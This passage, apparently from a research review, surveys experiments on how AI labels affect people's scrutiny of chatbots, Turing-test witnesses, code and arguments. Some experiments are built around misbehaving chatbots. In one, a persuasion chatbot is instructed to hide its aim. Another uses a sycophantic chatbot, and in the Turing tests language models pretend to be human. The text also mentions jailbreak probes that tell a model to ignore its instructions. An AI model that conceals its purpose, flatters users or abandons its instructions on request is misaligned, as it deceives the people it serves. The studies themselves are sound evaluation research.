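*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) is the cleanest comparison of this kind. The researchers analysed data from 334 German university students who exchanged answers to increasingly personal questions with an online partner. The partner's answers came from a real student or a language model, and the researchers described the partner as human or AI regardless of which it was. They had prepared all the answers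 beforehand, so a partner could not respond differently depending on the label a student had read.

Students who thought they were talking to an AI wrote shorter answers and felt less close to their partner. Kleinert and colleagues suggest that these students were less motivated to engage. So an AI label may not always make people work harder, as it might if it made them suspicious. But professional testers have other reasons to make an effort, and a shorter message can still be a good probe. The questions were fixed in advance, so the experiment could not show whether the label changes what people ask.

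Older work suggests that people are also less sociable with machines. *Conversation with and through computers* compared typed conversations with a simulated computer partner and with a human one. In both cases, people expected each turn to connect with the previous one, but they used significantly fewer acknowledgments, such as "okay", with the computer. In *Media Inequality in Conversation*, Shechtman and Horowitz (2003) had people converse with a computer that gave scripted replies. Those who believed they were talking to a person behaved differently, mainly in the parts of the conversation that concerned their relationship with the partner. This fits the idea that people have less reason to be polite to a machine, but being less polite doesn't necessarily mean asking harder questions.

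People don't necessarily end the conversation sooner, either. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), conversations averaged 12.2 exchanges in the AI condition and 11.4 in the human condition. Most of the difference came from one of the two studies (13.2 against 11.6), and the averages in the other were almost equal. Conversation length also depends on how the partner replies, so these figures are weaker evidence about labels than Kleinert and colleagues' experiment. Comparing people's existing chats with a chatbot and with their friends would provide even weaker evidence, because those chats would also differ in subject, familiarity and much else.

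### Telling people what the AI is trying to do

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared knowing that content comes from an AI with knowing the AI's purpose. They randomly assigned 1,500 British adults to one of three descriptions of the same chatbot, which argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no label, and another saw a prominent label stating that the content was AI-generated. The third saw the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, which included the position it would argue for, its method and an order to hide its aim.

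| What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label made almost no difference, probably because people already knew they were talking to an AI. In all three groups, including the one given no label, 98–99% said afterwards that they had been. The PARRY interviewers, by contrast, mostly had no reason to doubt that they were talking to patients, so this result does not show that telling them about the machine would have made no difference.

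People who read the instructions found the chatbot more manipulative and reported arguing against it more in their heads or in the chat, but they were not significantly angrier. They sent an average of 3.4 messages, compared with 3.0 in the group without a label. Evaluators who know what a system is trying to do may therefore resist it more and persist slightly longer. It remains unclear whether people probed the chatbot's claims more skilfully, because the researchers assigned the policy to discuss and measured counterarguing with a questionnaire.

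A less specific warning seems to have less effect. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) analysed 2,610 people who talked to the same *sycophantic* chatbot, which tended to agree with its users and flatter them. Some saw no label, some saw only that it was an AI, and others saw a warning, for example that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. The labels changed how people perceived the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. This warning described something the chatbot might do, whereas Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's card stated what it was about to do. People may also find it harder to resist a chatbot that agrees with them than one that is trying to change their minds.

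Even the halving of persuasion in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment could mean only that participants became stricter. The chatbot had instructions to persuade people with facts and evidence, and the experiment did not measure whether participants rejected its false claims more often than its true ones. If most of its claims were sound, some of the extra resistance was overcorrection.

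## Turing tests, where interrogators know a machine is present

The psychiatrists who interviewed PARRY had little reason to suspect a program, so they could easily explain away its odd replies. In a Turing test, the interrogator knows from the start that a machine is taking part, and their only task is to identify it. Interrogators are still blind evaluators, since nobody tells them which witness is the machine, but they can be as suspicious as they like and ask whatever they want. If knowing that an AI is present were enough to make people probe well, interrogators should do well in these tests.

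### Turing's interrogator and jury

The test began as a three-player game in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950). An interrogator sends written questions to a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

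Turing changed the rules of his imitation game in a BBC radio discussion, *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (Turing and Braithwaite, 1952). A jury questioned one witness at a time. Each jury had to give many verdicts, and some of the witnesses would be "a man and not a machine". To pass, the machine had to fool a "considerable proportion" of the jury. If every witness were a machine, a jury could get a perfect score by always answering "machine". With people included, a jury can also raise false alarms by mistaking a person for a machine. A fair test of error-finding needs sound items as well as faulty ones for the same reason.

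The jury could ask anything. According to IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, Turing added that the questions need not be real questions, "any more than questions in a law court are really questions". The machine could use tricks too, such as pretending to be a foreigner to excuse its ignorance of local culture.

Turing required that a judge "should not be expert about machines". *Passed the Turing Test* (2024), which quotes this requirement, interprets it as a challenge to critics who were sure of human superiority, though it also made the test somewhat easier for the machine. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) suggests that Turing also excluded experts because he thought they were biased against machines. People tend to decide that a task never required intelligence once a machine can do it.

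Turing had already considered how expertise affects a verdict. Proudfoot, in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, quotes a 1948 report in which Turing described an early version of the game. A poor chess player played either another poor player or a "paper machine", a person working through a program's rules by hand, and might find it hard to tell which. In the same report, Turing wrote that two people could disagree about whether an object is intelligent because one of them "would have found out the rules of its behaviour". Turing's jurors have not found out the rules, so they are in much the same position as testers who know they may be dealing with an AI but not how it tends to fail.

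### Games against language models

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran the three-player game with 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays research participants. The interrogator chatted with a person and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose which was human. Interrogators "know that one of those witnesses is a human", as Jones explains in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, and that the other is an AI.

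The researchers instructed all the language models to convince the interrogator that they were human. Some models were also given a *persona*, that of an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. The researchers included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators could recognise a weak machine. The table gives the results of all 1,023 games, with sensitivity calculated from the accuracy figures.

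| Machine | Chosen as the human | Interrogators' accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 27% | −0.9 |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 56% | 44% | −0.2 |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 38% | 62% | 0.4 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 64% | 0.5 |
| ELIZA | 23% | 77% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 79% | 1.1 |

Interrogators knew that a machine was present in all of these games, yet their accuracy ranged from 27% to 79%. The two GPT-4.5 rows are especially informative because the model was the same and the researchers assigned the machines at random. A few instructions about character and style reduced accuracy from 64% to 27%.

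The median five-minute game contained only eight messages, so Jones and Bergen ran 396 more games with 205 Prolific participants, who had to keep talking for 15 minutes. Interrogators chose GPT-5, which replaced the discontinued GPT-4.5, as the human in 59% of its games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. In the five-minute games with Prolific participants, interrogators had chosen LLaMa 65% of the time. The extra time may have helped them a little, but a difference of this size could easily be chance. Interrogators who exchanged more messages within the 15 minutes were no more accurate.

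None of this shows how much the interrogators gained from knowing that a machine was present, because nobody questioned the same witnesses without knowing it. Researchers could ask some people to chat with both witnesses for another purpose, such as choosing a teammate, and only afterwards reveal that one was a machine. To learn whether the knowledge improves probing, they would need to compare this group's questions, and not just its verdicts, with those of ordinary interrogators, since people who asked poor questions might still recognise a machine once they knew to look for one.

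Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025) got almost the opposite result in *The Imitation Game According To Turing*. They tried to follow Turing's rules closely, set no time limit, and excluded people from the computer science and philosophy departments to avoid expert interrogators. Of 37 interrogators, 36 (97%) correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo. In 37 separate games between a man and a woman, which Turing had proposed as the benchmark, only 16 interrogators (43%) identified the man.

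Temtsin and colleagues argue that the usual five-minute limit misreads Turing, who predicted how well machines would do after five minutes of questioning but did not make this a rule. Only 4 of their 74 games ended within five minutes, and games with the machine lasted about 14 minutes on average. Still, time is unlikely to explain much of the difference, because game length did not predict accuracy in their data and tripling the time had little effect in Jones and Bergen's.

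The instructions given to the model may matter more. GPT-4-Turbo was told to make frequent grammatical errors, but also to answer formally, in no more than two sentences. GPT-4o, which had no persona in Jones and Bergen's games, was also easy to recognise. These non-experts may have done so well because the machine wrote roughly as people expect a machine to write. The two experiments also differed in the model, the participants and the setting, so this explanation is only plausible.

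### Why suspicion cannot explain the 27%

Asking an interrogator which of two witnesses is human measures sensitivity almost independently of the criterion. Suppose each witness seems human to some degree, which varies between conversations along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The real person seems more human than the machine by d′ on average, and the interrogator picks whichever witness seems more human.

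The interrogator is right whenever the person's impression minus the machine's is above zero. This difference averages d′ and has a standard deviation of √2, because the variances of two independent impressions add up. The accuracy is therefore the share of a standard bell curve that lies below d′/√2, which gives:

d′ = √2 × z(accuracy)

When exactly one of two witnesses is a machine, the interrogator only has to compare them and doesn't need a cut-off for how human a witness must seem. An interrogator who distrusts everybody marks both witnesses down equally, which leaves the difference between them unchanged. An interrogator might prefer the witness on the left of the screen, but if the machine is equally likely to be on either side, this habit only pulls accuracy towards 50%.

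An accuracy of 27% gives a z of −0.61 and a d′ of −0.87, whereas guessing would give a d′ of zero. Reversing every verdict would have given 73% accuracy, so the conversations did contain differences between GPT-4.5 and real people, but the interrogators interpreted them the wrong way round. As in lie detection, accuracy this far below chance suggests that the cues were misleading.

Jones and Bergen offer a similar explanation. Interrogators compare each witness with their own ideas of how humans and AI systems behave, and a machine can fit the idea of a human better than a real person does. Jones and Bergen wonder whether the human witnesses would have done as well as GPT-4.5 if someone had told them to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

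Tests with one witness at a time, like Turing's jury version, are harder to interpret because interrogators can mistake people for machines. This happened in the early years of the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* reports that one judge rated two programs above the woman the organisers honoured as the most human participant.

In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, each interrogator talked to one witness for five minutes. Interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and real people to be human 67% of the time, as Temtsin and colleagues report. If "machine" counts as reporting a failure, the hit rate for GPT-4 was 46% and the false-alarm rate for real people was 33%. This gives a d′ of 0.34, so the interrogators were weak at telling the two apart, and a criterion of 0.27, so they were somewhat reluctant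 to say "machine".

More suspicious interrogators with the same d′ (ability to tell people from machines) could have lowered GPT-4's pass rate from 54% to 40%, but they would also have called 47% of real people machines. A warning about clever chatbots could produce this change without making anyone better at recognising GPT-4. When interrogators must choose which of two witnesses is human, the warning would improve accuracy only if it helped them compare the two.

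### Which questions exposed the machine

Jones and Bergen sorted the games by the interrogators' strategies, and one game could involve several.

| Strategy | Share of games |
|---|---|
| Small talk about daily life or personal details | 61% |
| Opinions, emotions, humour and experiences | 50% |
| Asking directly whether the witness was human | 19% |
| Testing awareness of the situation, such as the weather | 13% |
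| Testing knowledge and reasoning | 12% |

The most accurate interrogators used less common strategies, such as saying strange things (nonsense words or random keystrokes) or trying a *jailbreak*, a message meant to make a language model abandon its instructions. A jailbreak might tell the model to ignore everything it had read before. Questions about the weather or human experience were among the least effective.

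Interrogators learn almost nothing from a good answer to a question about experience. Such questions probably appeal to people because a machine has never felt the wind or been in love, but its training data contain many descriptions of both, so it is about as likely as a person to answer well. If nonsense helps interrogators identify a machine at all, it does so in a different way. Jones and Bergen suggest that it may take the model outside the kinds of conversation it usually handles.

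They also warn that the strategies might be linked to higher accuracy only because good interrogators use them more often. Suppose half of the games have a skilled interrogator, who is right 70% of the time whatever they ask, and half have an unskilled one, who is right 45% of the time. If the skilled interrogators say something strange in 30% of their games and the unskilled ones in 5%, accuracy will be 66% in the games with strange remarks and 56% in the others, even though the remarks have no effect on accuracy.

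The undergraduates were more accurate than the Prolific participants with all but one of the strategies, which suggests they had some general advantage. They shared a campus with the human witnesses and could recognise local details. An experiment that assigned questions at random would separate the effect of the question from the skill of the person asking it.

Neither self-rated knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots consistently predicted accuracy across the two groups, and neither predicted it in the 15-minute games. People may be poor judges of their own knowledge, and Jones and Bergen did not specifically recruit experts. They propose testing specialists, paying people for correct answers, or letting them practise with feedback. Professional testers have all three advantages, so the result applies more to ordinary users than to them.

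Some participants had wrong beliefs about AI. Many who judged ELIZA to be human did so because it did not behave like the AI systems they knew. One said, "I don't think AI would be so rude". ELIZA was no more humanlike than GPT-4o in most respects, but it lacked the politeness that people had learned to associate with chatbots.

The reasons interrogators gave for their verdicts also show how recognising a machine differs from finding its faults. Interrogators cited linguistic style most often, in 27% of games, but the more accurate verdicts tended to rest on how the witness handled questions or on what it did not know. One interrogator decided that a witness was human because it had made an error, which a person looking for faults would have marked as a failure. The best giveaway may be something the machine does too well, and interrogators in a Turing test have no reason to report a false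 statement that a person might also make. Jailbreaks are one of the few probes that serve both purposes, because a model that drops its instructions on request shows both that it is a machine and that it does not follow them reliably.

### A misleading cue in Finnish

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a machine to be easier to recognise in Finnish than in English, because models learn from much less Finnish text and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the formal language. In 36 games in May 2026, interrogators sent each question to another participant and to ChatGPT 5.2. After each pair of answers, they said which answer they thought was the human's and why. They gave a final verdict after at least three questions.

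Of the final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. With so few games, the true accuracy among people who reached a decision could be anywhere from about a third to two-thirds. The 178 verdicts on individual questions are more useful because they show what misled people. Segersven and Henttonen scored each type of reason by subtracting the wrong verdicts from the right ones and dividing by the total, including undecided verdicts. Scores range from −1, if every verdict was wrong, to 1, if every verdict was right.

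| Main reason for the verdict | Verdicts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Memories, feelings, tastes and other signs of a self | 73 | 0.14 |
| Language and style | 58 | −0.35 |
| What language models can or cannot do | 24 | 0.29 |
| Knowledge of physical surroundings | 14 | 0.00 |
| Consistency with earlier answers | 9 | −0.11 |

Half of the interrogators began by judging the language, which was the worst approach. In 23 cases they cited colloquial Finnish, always as a sign of a human. They were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided 6 times. In one game, the interrogator asked what advice the witnesses would give their ten-year-old selves. The first said not to worry so much about what others thought. The second recommended exercise, and buying Bitcoin at 18. The interrogator judged the first witness to be human because of a missing comma and an informal verb, but the second was the human.

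The machine wrote informally because its instructions included using everyday expressions and incomplete sentences. The model had written these instructions itself at the researchers' request. The researchers also told it how long the human's answer was so that it could match the length. Matching the length removed a clue that interrogators might have used in an ordinary chat.

In earlier games of this kind between groups of people, outsiders pretending to belong to a community usually gave themselves away by how they spoke. The interrogators were therefore applying a sensible test for human impostors to a machine that did not share this weakness. Knowing that one witness was a machine already made them suspicious enough, but they also needed to know that language models can write colloquial Finnish.

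Verdicts based on what language models can do scored highest, which is the best hint in these tests that specific knowledge helps. But there were only 24 such verdicts, and their advantage was not quite statistically significant (p = .059). The category also includes interrogators' assumptions about AI, so it mixes correct and incorrect beliefs. As in Jones and Bergen's games, the approaches were not randomly assigned, and people who know more about language models may also be more careful interrogators.

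Interrogators' confidence was a poor guide to which approach worked. Those who had relied at least once on signs of a self were less confident in their final verdicts, although this approach did slightly better than chance. Interrogators may feel unsure after reading two believable answers about a witness's childhood, and can feel certain but be wrong after spotting a slang word.

### Reading someone else's interrogation

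The people who read the PARRY transcripts had to rely on questions from interviewers who did not know about the program. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) instead used 500 conversations from an earlier Turing test, in which interrogators had tried to find out whether a single witness was human. In this *displaced* test, 109 undergraduates each read 50 of the transcripts, knowing that some of the witnesses were AIs.

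The original interrogators were right 64.8% of the time, but the student readers only 48.6%. Both groups knew that a machine might be present and saw the same words, but the students, like the PARRY readers, could not ask their own questions. They also could not see how long a reply took. The students agreed with the interrogators on only 55% of verdicts, so they judged differently as well as less accurately.

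Part of the gap may have other causes. The interrogators came from social media, whereas the readers were students earning course credit, who may have tired of reading 50 conversations. But Rathi and colleagues found that the readers recognised humans and ELIZA about as well as the interrogators had. Their difficulty was with the GPT models, so general carelessness does not explain the gap very well.

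The readers called the most convincing GPT-4 witness human 78% of the time and real people human 58.2% of the time. Counting "machine" as the positive response, this gives a d′ of about −0.57. A general tendency to answer "human" would have raised both percentages and does not explain the gap between them, so the readers must have used cues that favoured the machine, as the interrogators did with GPT-4.5.

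Language models made a similar mistake when the researchers asked them to judge the same transcripts, a setup known as an *inverted* Turing test. GPT-4 was right 36.4% of the time and GPT-3.5 31.4%, although both recognised ELIZA every time. Being the same kind of system as the witness did not help GPT-4, which called the most convincing GPT-4 witness human in 70.9% of cases but real people human in only 34.8%.

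Practice did seem to help. The undergraduates became more accurate as they read more transcripts, even though nobody told them whether they were right. Many said they first checked grammar and formality, and later looked for misplaced slang and excessive informality. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 36.4% to 58% when it judged 50 transcripts in a row and could look back at the earlier ones, though this was a single sample. The undergraduates and GPT-4 both knew from the first transcript that some witnesses were machines.

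## Finding bugs in code labelled as AI-written

Checking AI-written code for faults is much closer to testing an AI system than looking for signs that a Turing test witness is a machine. Code also suits experiments on the effect of an AI label, because whether a program has a bug is usually a matter of fact. Researchers can show the same faulty program to people who know that an AI wrote it and to people who don't, then compare how many bugs each group finds.

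### Repairing Copilot's mistakes

In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (2024), Tang, Chen and colleagues asked 28 people from a university, mostly computer science students, to check and repair code that GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant, had written for three small Java programs. One program found a path across a grid of numbers, one was a calculator and one managed a zoo. The researchers had worded their requests so that Copilot would make mistakes of various kinds, 12 in all. In the zoo program, for example, the code for creating a lion set the colour of its feathers.

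The researchers told 14 randomly chosen participants that Copilot had written the code and told the other 14 nothing about its origin. Both groups saw the same code and had 20 minutes for each program. They could ask Copilot for help but could not use the internet.

The informed group fixed 57.7% of the bugs, about 6.9 per person, and the blind group fixed 44.6%, about 5.4 per person (p = .042). The informed group did better on eight of the 12 bugs, equally well on three and worse on one. Afterwards, 11 of the 14 people in the blind group said they had not realised an AI had written the code, although they had been using Copilot themselves.

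Both groups knew that their task was to find and repair mistakes. If the effect is real, knowing the source therefore helped people who were already checking, rather than just alerting them that the code might contain bugs.

The size of the effect is very uncertain. With a p-value this close to .05, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about half a percentage point to about 26 points. Groups of 14 can also differ in skill by chance, and these participants ranged from people who had just finished an introductory Java course to people with years of experience. The eight-to-one split adds little support because the same 28 people worked on all the bugs, so a few strong programmers in the informed group could have produced it.

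Tang and colleagues also tracked participants' eye movements and their actions in the programming software. The table shows some of the differences they reported.

| Measure | Informed group compared with blind group | p |
|---|---|---|
| Time with eyes fixed on the material | 23% more | .050 |
| Self-rated effort | 14% more | .042 |
| Searching and tracing through the code | 65% more | .078 |
| Use of Copilot | 84% more | .093 |
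| Use of the clipboard | 31% less | .017 |
| Time reading the task instructions | 28% less | .029 |

Tang and colleagues count results with p below .10 as "partially" significant, which is a lenient standard for a study with so many measures. They compared the groups on roughly two dozen measures and report ten such results, whereas chance alone would produce about two or three. The label therefore probably changed something about how people worked, but it is hard to know which differences are real. None would survive a strict correction for the number of tests, not even the difference in bugs fixed. That result still deserves more weight than the others because it was the obvious one to look at.

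### Were the informed programmers sharper?

The informed group may have fixed more bugs because they got more help from Copilot. They used it nearly twice as often, perhaps because hearing about it reminded them that it was there, and participants said it was useful for ideas, syntax and explaining lines of code. An experiment without an assistant would show how much of the gain came from people's own checking.

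The informed group may also have been readier to treat code as faulty. Every routine that participants had to check contained at least one bug, so the study has a hit rate but no false-alarm rate. If the blind group would have wrongly altered 10% of sound routines, the signal detection model shows that a lower cut-off for calling code faulty could have produced all of the informed group's extra fixes with no change in sensitivity (d′). The informed group would then have wrongly altered 17% of sound routines.

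This explanation is less convincing here because participants had to fix bugs, not just flag them. Being suspicious isn't enough to fix the lion, for example, because someone has to work out that it should have fur. Suspicion could still remove an unnoticed bug if it led someone to rewrite the code. Some participants did delete large parts of the generated code and write their own, though this can equally well replace code that was fine.

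A third possibility is that the label affected where people looked. Several participants believed that AI code tends to have good syntax but poor logic. One said that Copilot's repetitive blocks were usually all correct or all incorrect, so they needed less attention. These beliefs matched the bugs only partly, because five of the 12 bugs were wrong values or calls to the wrong component, like the lion's feathers. They may also be out of date, since logs printed in the paper are from late 2022.

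### Human code under an AI label

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tested professionals, using only code that people had written. The 32 participants came from 20 organisations and had worked in the software industry for seven years on average. Each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines, presented as *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to a shared program that someone has to review before they are added. The code came from two open-source projects and dated from before October 2021, when AI coding tools were not yet in general use. The researchers then added faults and examples of poor style.

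Two of the four files contained one or two passages labelled as written by CodeForgeAI, a fictional tool. The researchers rotated the labels so that some participants saw a given passage labelled and others saw it unlabelled. They also told participants to imagine a company that required labels on all AI-generated code. Participants therefore had reason to take unlabelled code as human-written, so the study is closer to a comparison of AI and human labels than to a comparison of an AI label and no label.

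Reviewers looked at code for longer when it had a label. The label added about 5 seconds to the 15 they spent on one six-line passage, and about 15 seconds, or 60%, to the time they spent on a more complex 25-line passage. It made little difference to the shortest passages.

Khojah and colleagues measured thoroughness by the length of *saccades*, the quick jumps the eye makes between points. Short jumps suggest line-by-line reading and long ones suggest skimming. The label had no detectable effect on saccade length, even though many participants said they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly. Khojah and colleagues conclude that the extra time did not make the reviews more thorough.

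That conclusion may be too pessimistic. Someone who reads a difficult passage twice, with jumps of the same length each time, spends twice as long on it and may well notice more. Counting the faults that people found in labelled and unlabelled passages would test this. The researchers had planted suitable faults, but only to make the reviews realistic. They told participants that their performance would not be assessed, and they did not record how many faults each person found.

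In interviews, 20 of the 32 participants said that they had applied the same approach and criteria to all the code, though even they tended to give the labelled passages a quick extra look. The other 12 had changed what they looked for, and the direction depended on how much they trusted AI:

- Those with more trust expected sound logic but poor style, so they concentrated on readability and consistency with the rest of the code. A test manager thought that "AI makes quality problems more than the humans" and that people make more logical errors.
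- Those with less trust expected the AI to misunderstand its task, so they concentrated on logic. One developer thought that AI mistakes were more likely than human ones to get past automated tests.

The same label could therefore help one reviewer find a logical error and lead another to miss it. Group averages could hide both effects, so a study would be more informative if it measured reviewers' trust beforehand, planted both kinds of fault, and checked whether each reviewer who found more of one kind with the label found fewer of the other.

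### Patches labelled as machine-made

Similar experiments predate the spread of AI assistants. They used *automated program repair*, in which software generates a patch for a known bug and usually checks it by running the program's tests. In *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review*, Bertram, Hong and colleagues (2020) gave ten students six patches for a large chart-drawing program, four written by people and two generated by a repair tool. Each student saw three patches under the tool's name and three under an invented human programmer's, regardless of their true source, and accepted or rejected each one.

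| | Machine label | Human label |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65% | 60% |
| Patches accepted | 60% | 52% |
| Average time per patch | 348 seconds | 350 seconds |

None of these differences is statistically significant. With only about 30 reviews under each label, the study had a good chance of detecting a difference in accuracy only if it was roughly 35 percentage points or more.

Bertram and colleagues reported that students spent more of their time on the changed code when a patch was labelled as human-written, and more on the tests when it was labelled as machine-written. This could be a sensible adjustment, because repair tools often produce patches that pass the available tests without properly fixing the bug, so a careful reviewer should check whether the tests are good enough. But eye tracking can't distinguish a reviewer who is doing that from one who is reassured because the patch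 passes the tests, and who could therefore miss a bad fix.

The evidence for this shift is also weaker than it looks. The paper reports p < .05 for the main test, but the test statistic, F(1, 5) = 2.149, corresponds to a p-value of about .20, so one of the two figures seems to be wrong. A separate test of attention to the changed code was significant.

Huang, Leach and colleagues (2020), in *Biases and Differences in Code Review*, used eye tracking and brain imaging to study 37 students as they reviewed pull requests attributed to a man, a woman or a machine. The students accepted fewer of the pull requests attributed to a machine, although Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, describe the difference as small. Because the experiment controlled for code quality, the lower acceptance rate is evidence of bias against the machine label, not of better judgement.

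### Right and wrong verdicts

In the largest experiment, reported in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) asked 385 people to review a set of changes and accept or reject a proposed revision. The revision was either correct or incorrect, the surrounding code was simple or complex, and the label credited a human or an AI. The design measures both misses (accepting an incorrect revision) and false alarms (rejecting a correct one), so it can distinguish sharper reviewers from stricter ones.

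The AI label had no statistically supported effect on either kind of mistake. Reviewers did accept incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. But there was no statistical support for the label mattering more in complex code, where Khojah and colleagues saw the largest increase in reading time.

This is the best evidence on scoring, but it contradicts Tang and colleagues less clearly than it seems to. If each person judged one revision, and the combinations of label and correctness were equally common, each combination would have about 96 people. A difference between two groups of that size has a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points, so the study could have missed an effect as large as the 13 points Tang and colleagues found.

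The tasks also differed. Singh and colleagues' participants received a specific revision and a yes-or-no choice, which leaves less room for probing. Tang and colleagues' participants had to search whole programs, decide what to run and write a repair. Knowing the source may help people search but do little for their judgement of code already in front of them. That would reconcile the two results, although neither experiment was designed to test it.

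The four studies with detailed measurements compare as follows.

| Study | Comparison | Time | Attention | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | AI label or nothing | More | More searching | More bugs fixed |
| Khojah and colleagues | AI label with prompt, or nothing | More, on complex code | Same scanning, but some changed criteria | Not scored |
| Bertram and colleagues | Machine or human label | Same | More on tests, less on code | No significant difference |
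| Singh and colleagues | AI or human label | – | – | No supported effect |

Reviewers probably do spend more time on code they think came from a language model, since both experiments that looked for this effect found it. The evidence that the label leads them to find more bugs comes from one small study. No study has shown that the label helps them tell faulty code from sound code.

### The label and the prompt

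A label on AI-written code sometimes comes with the *prompt*, the request that someone typed to get the code. The label gives a reviewer a reason to be suspicious, but with the prompt, the reviewer can also check whether the code does what was requested. As in lie detection, having something to check seems more likely to improve d′ than suspicion alone.

The two could not be separated in Khojah and colleagues' experiment. The researchers included the prompt, the name of the tool and the date in their label, and highlighted the whole passage on the screen. Fourteen participants said they had used the prompt. Five treated it as a requirement the code had to meet, seven as documentation that explained the code, and two as both. Those who treated it as a requirement looked back and forth between the prompt and the code, which takes time whoever wrote the code. For instance, one label quoted a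 request for a formula to convert Celsius to Kelvin, while the description inside the function mentioned Fahrenheit, a mismatch a reviewer could notice whatever they believed about AI.

Reading the label probably doesn't explain all the extra time, since the increase was largest for complex code and a label of a few lines should take about as long to read wherever it appears. Comparing a prompt with the code would take longer for complex code, so the 60% increase could come largely from the prompt.

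In Tang and colleagues' experiment, both groups could see the prompts, which appeared as comments in the code, so the presence of the prompts cannot explain why the informed group fixed more bugs. The label may still have made the prompts more useful. Someone who knows about Copilot would read a comment as the instruction Copilot was supposed to follow, while someone who thinks a person wrote the program would read it as a description that may be out of date.

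Tang and colleagues believe that informed participants paid more attention to the prompts, but the ratio they report suggests the opposite. The informed group had a higher ratio of time on code to time on comments (0.233 against 0.179). These figures would also mean that both groups spent more than four times as long on the comments as on the code, which seems implausible. The ratio may be inverted, in which case it supports their interpretation, but only weakly (p = .093).

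An experiment could separate the effects of the AI label and the request by presenting the same code with neither, with only the label, with only the request (described as a task given to a colleague), or with both. If the request alone helped as much as both together, organisations could get most of the benefit by attaching a clear statement of purpose to every change, including those that people write.

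### Reviews outside the laboratory

Programmers say they are stricter with AI code. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, and 61.1% said they required more evidence before approving an AI-written pull request than a human-written one. The share who would block approval if they still had doubts rose from 19.4% for human code to 43.9% for AI code. In signal detection terms, they report a lower criterion for calling code faulty. Many also described checks that could make them sharper, such as running the code themselves or reimplementing part of it.

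Surveys like this probably exaggerate the difference. *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, a similar survey from 2026, always asked about human code before asking the matching question about AI code, and its description told respondents that the purpose was to compare the two. People who answer both questions in a row may feel that they should give different answers. What people report can also differ from what they do. Some of Khojah and colleagues' participants said they had reviewed more thoroughly, but their eye movements did not show it, while others said they had changed nothing but looked at the labelled code anyway.

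*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-generated and human-written pull requests within the same projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Most of the AI-generated ones received no review, and AI agents did most of the reviewing of the rest. The AI-generated and human-written pull requests may have differed in size or importance, so this does not show that knowing the source makes people check less. But the stricter standards in the surveys often can't have any effect, because no person reviews the code.

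*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to AI programming systems, cites Tang and colleagues' laboratory results as strong evidence for labelling AI code where reviewers will see it. It argues that reviewers otherwise have to guess, so obvious AI code gets extra scrutiny and plausible AI code passes as ordinary work. The finding that most of the blind group never suspected an AI supports this argument well. The improvement in repairs is much weaker support for a general policy. Each participant's session also lasted only about two hours, so the experiment can't show whether people would keep responding to a label that is always there.

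## Finding errors in text labelled as AI-written

Readers usually have to find the faults in a text by thinking or looking things up, whereas programmers can run code to see whether it works. In some experiments, participants judge arguments or factual claims that the researchers already know to be wrong. In others, participants edit a text, and independent judges assess the result.

### Logical fallacies under five labels

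The clearest results come from Nahar and colleagues' work with online comments, in which a human label made people much more accepting of bad arguments. The 505 participants read a brief introduction to logical fallacies, then each rated 32 comments on news stories. Sixteen of the comments contained a fallacy, such as generalising from too few cases or treating tradition as proof. Some people saw a faulty comment on a given story, while others saw a sound one. Comments carried a human label, an AI label, one of two labels for mixed authorship, or no label.

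| Label | Faulty comments | Sound comments | Estimated d′ | Trust in the commenter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 | 3.77 | 0.3 | 3.69 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 | 3.86 | 0.3 | 3.39 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 | 3.88 | 0.9 | 3.06 |
| AI | 2.53 | 3.81 | 0.9 | 2.93 |
| None | 2.40 | 3.87 | 1.0 | 2.83 |

Each estimate of d′ is the gap in ratings between sound and faulty comments, divided by about 1.4 points, the spread of individual ratings implied by the published test statistics. The estimates are rough because they use the same spread for every group.

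All of the comments came from people who had used AI assistance, so "human with AI assistance" was the only true label. Readers who saw it did about as badly as those who saw the human label, so the true label made them much worse at recognising bad arguments than no label did.

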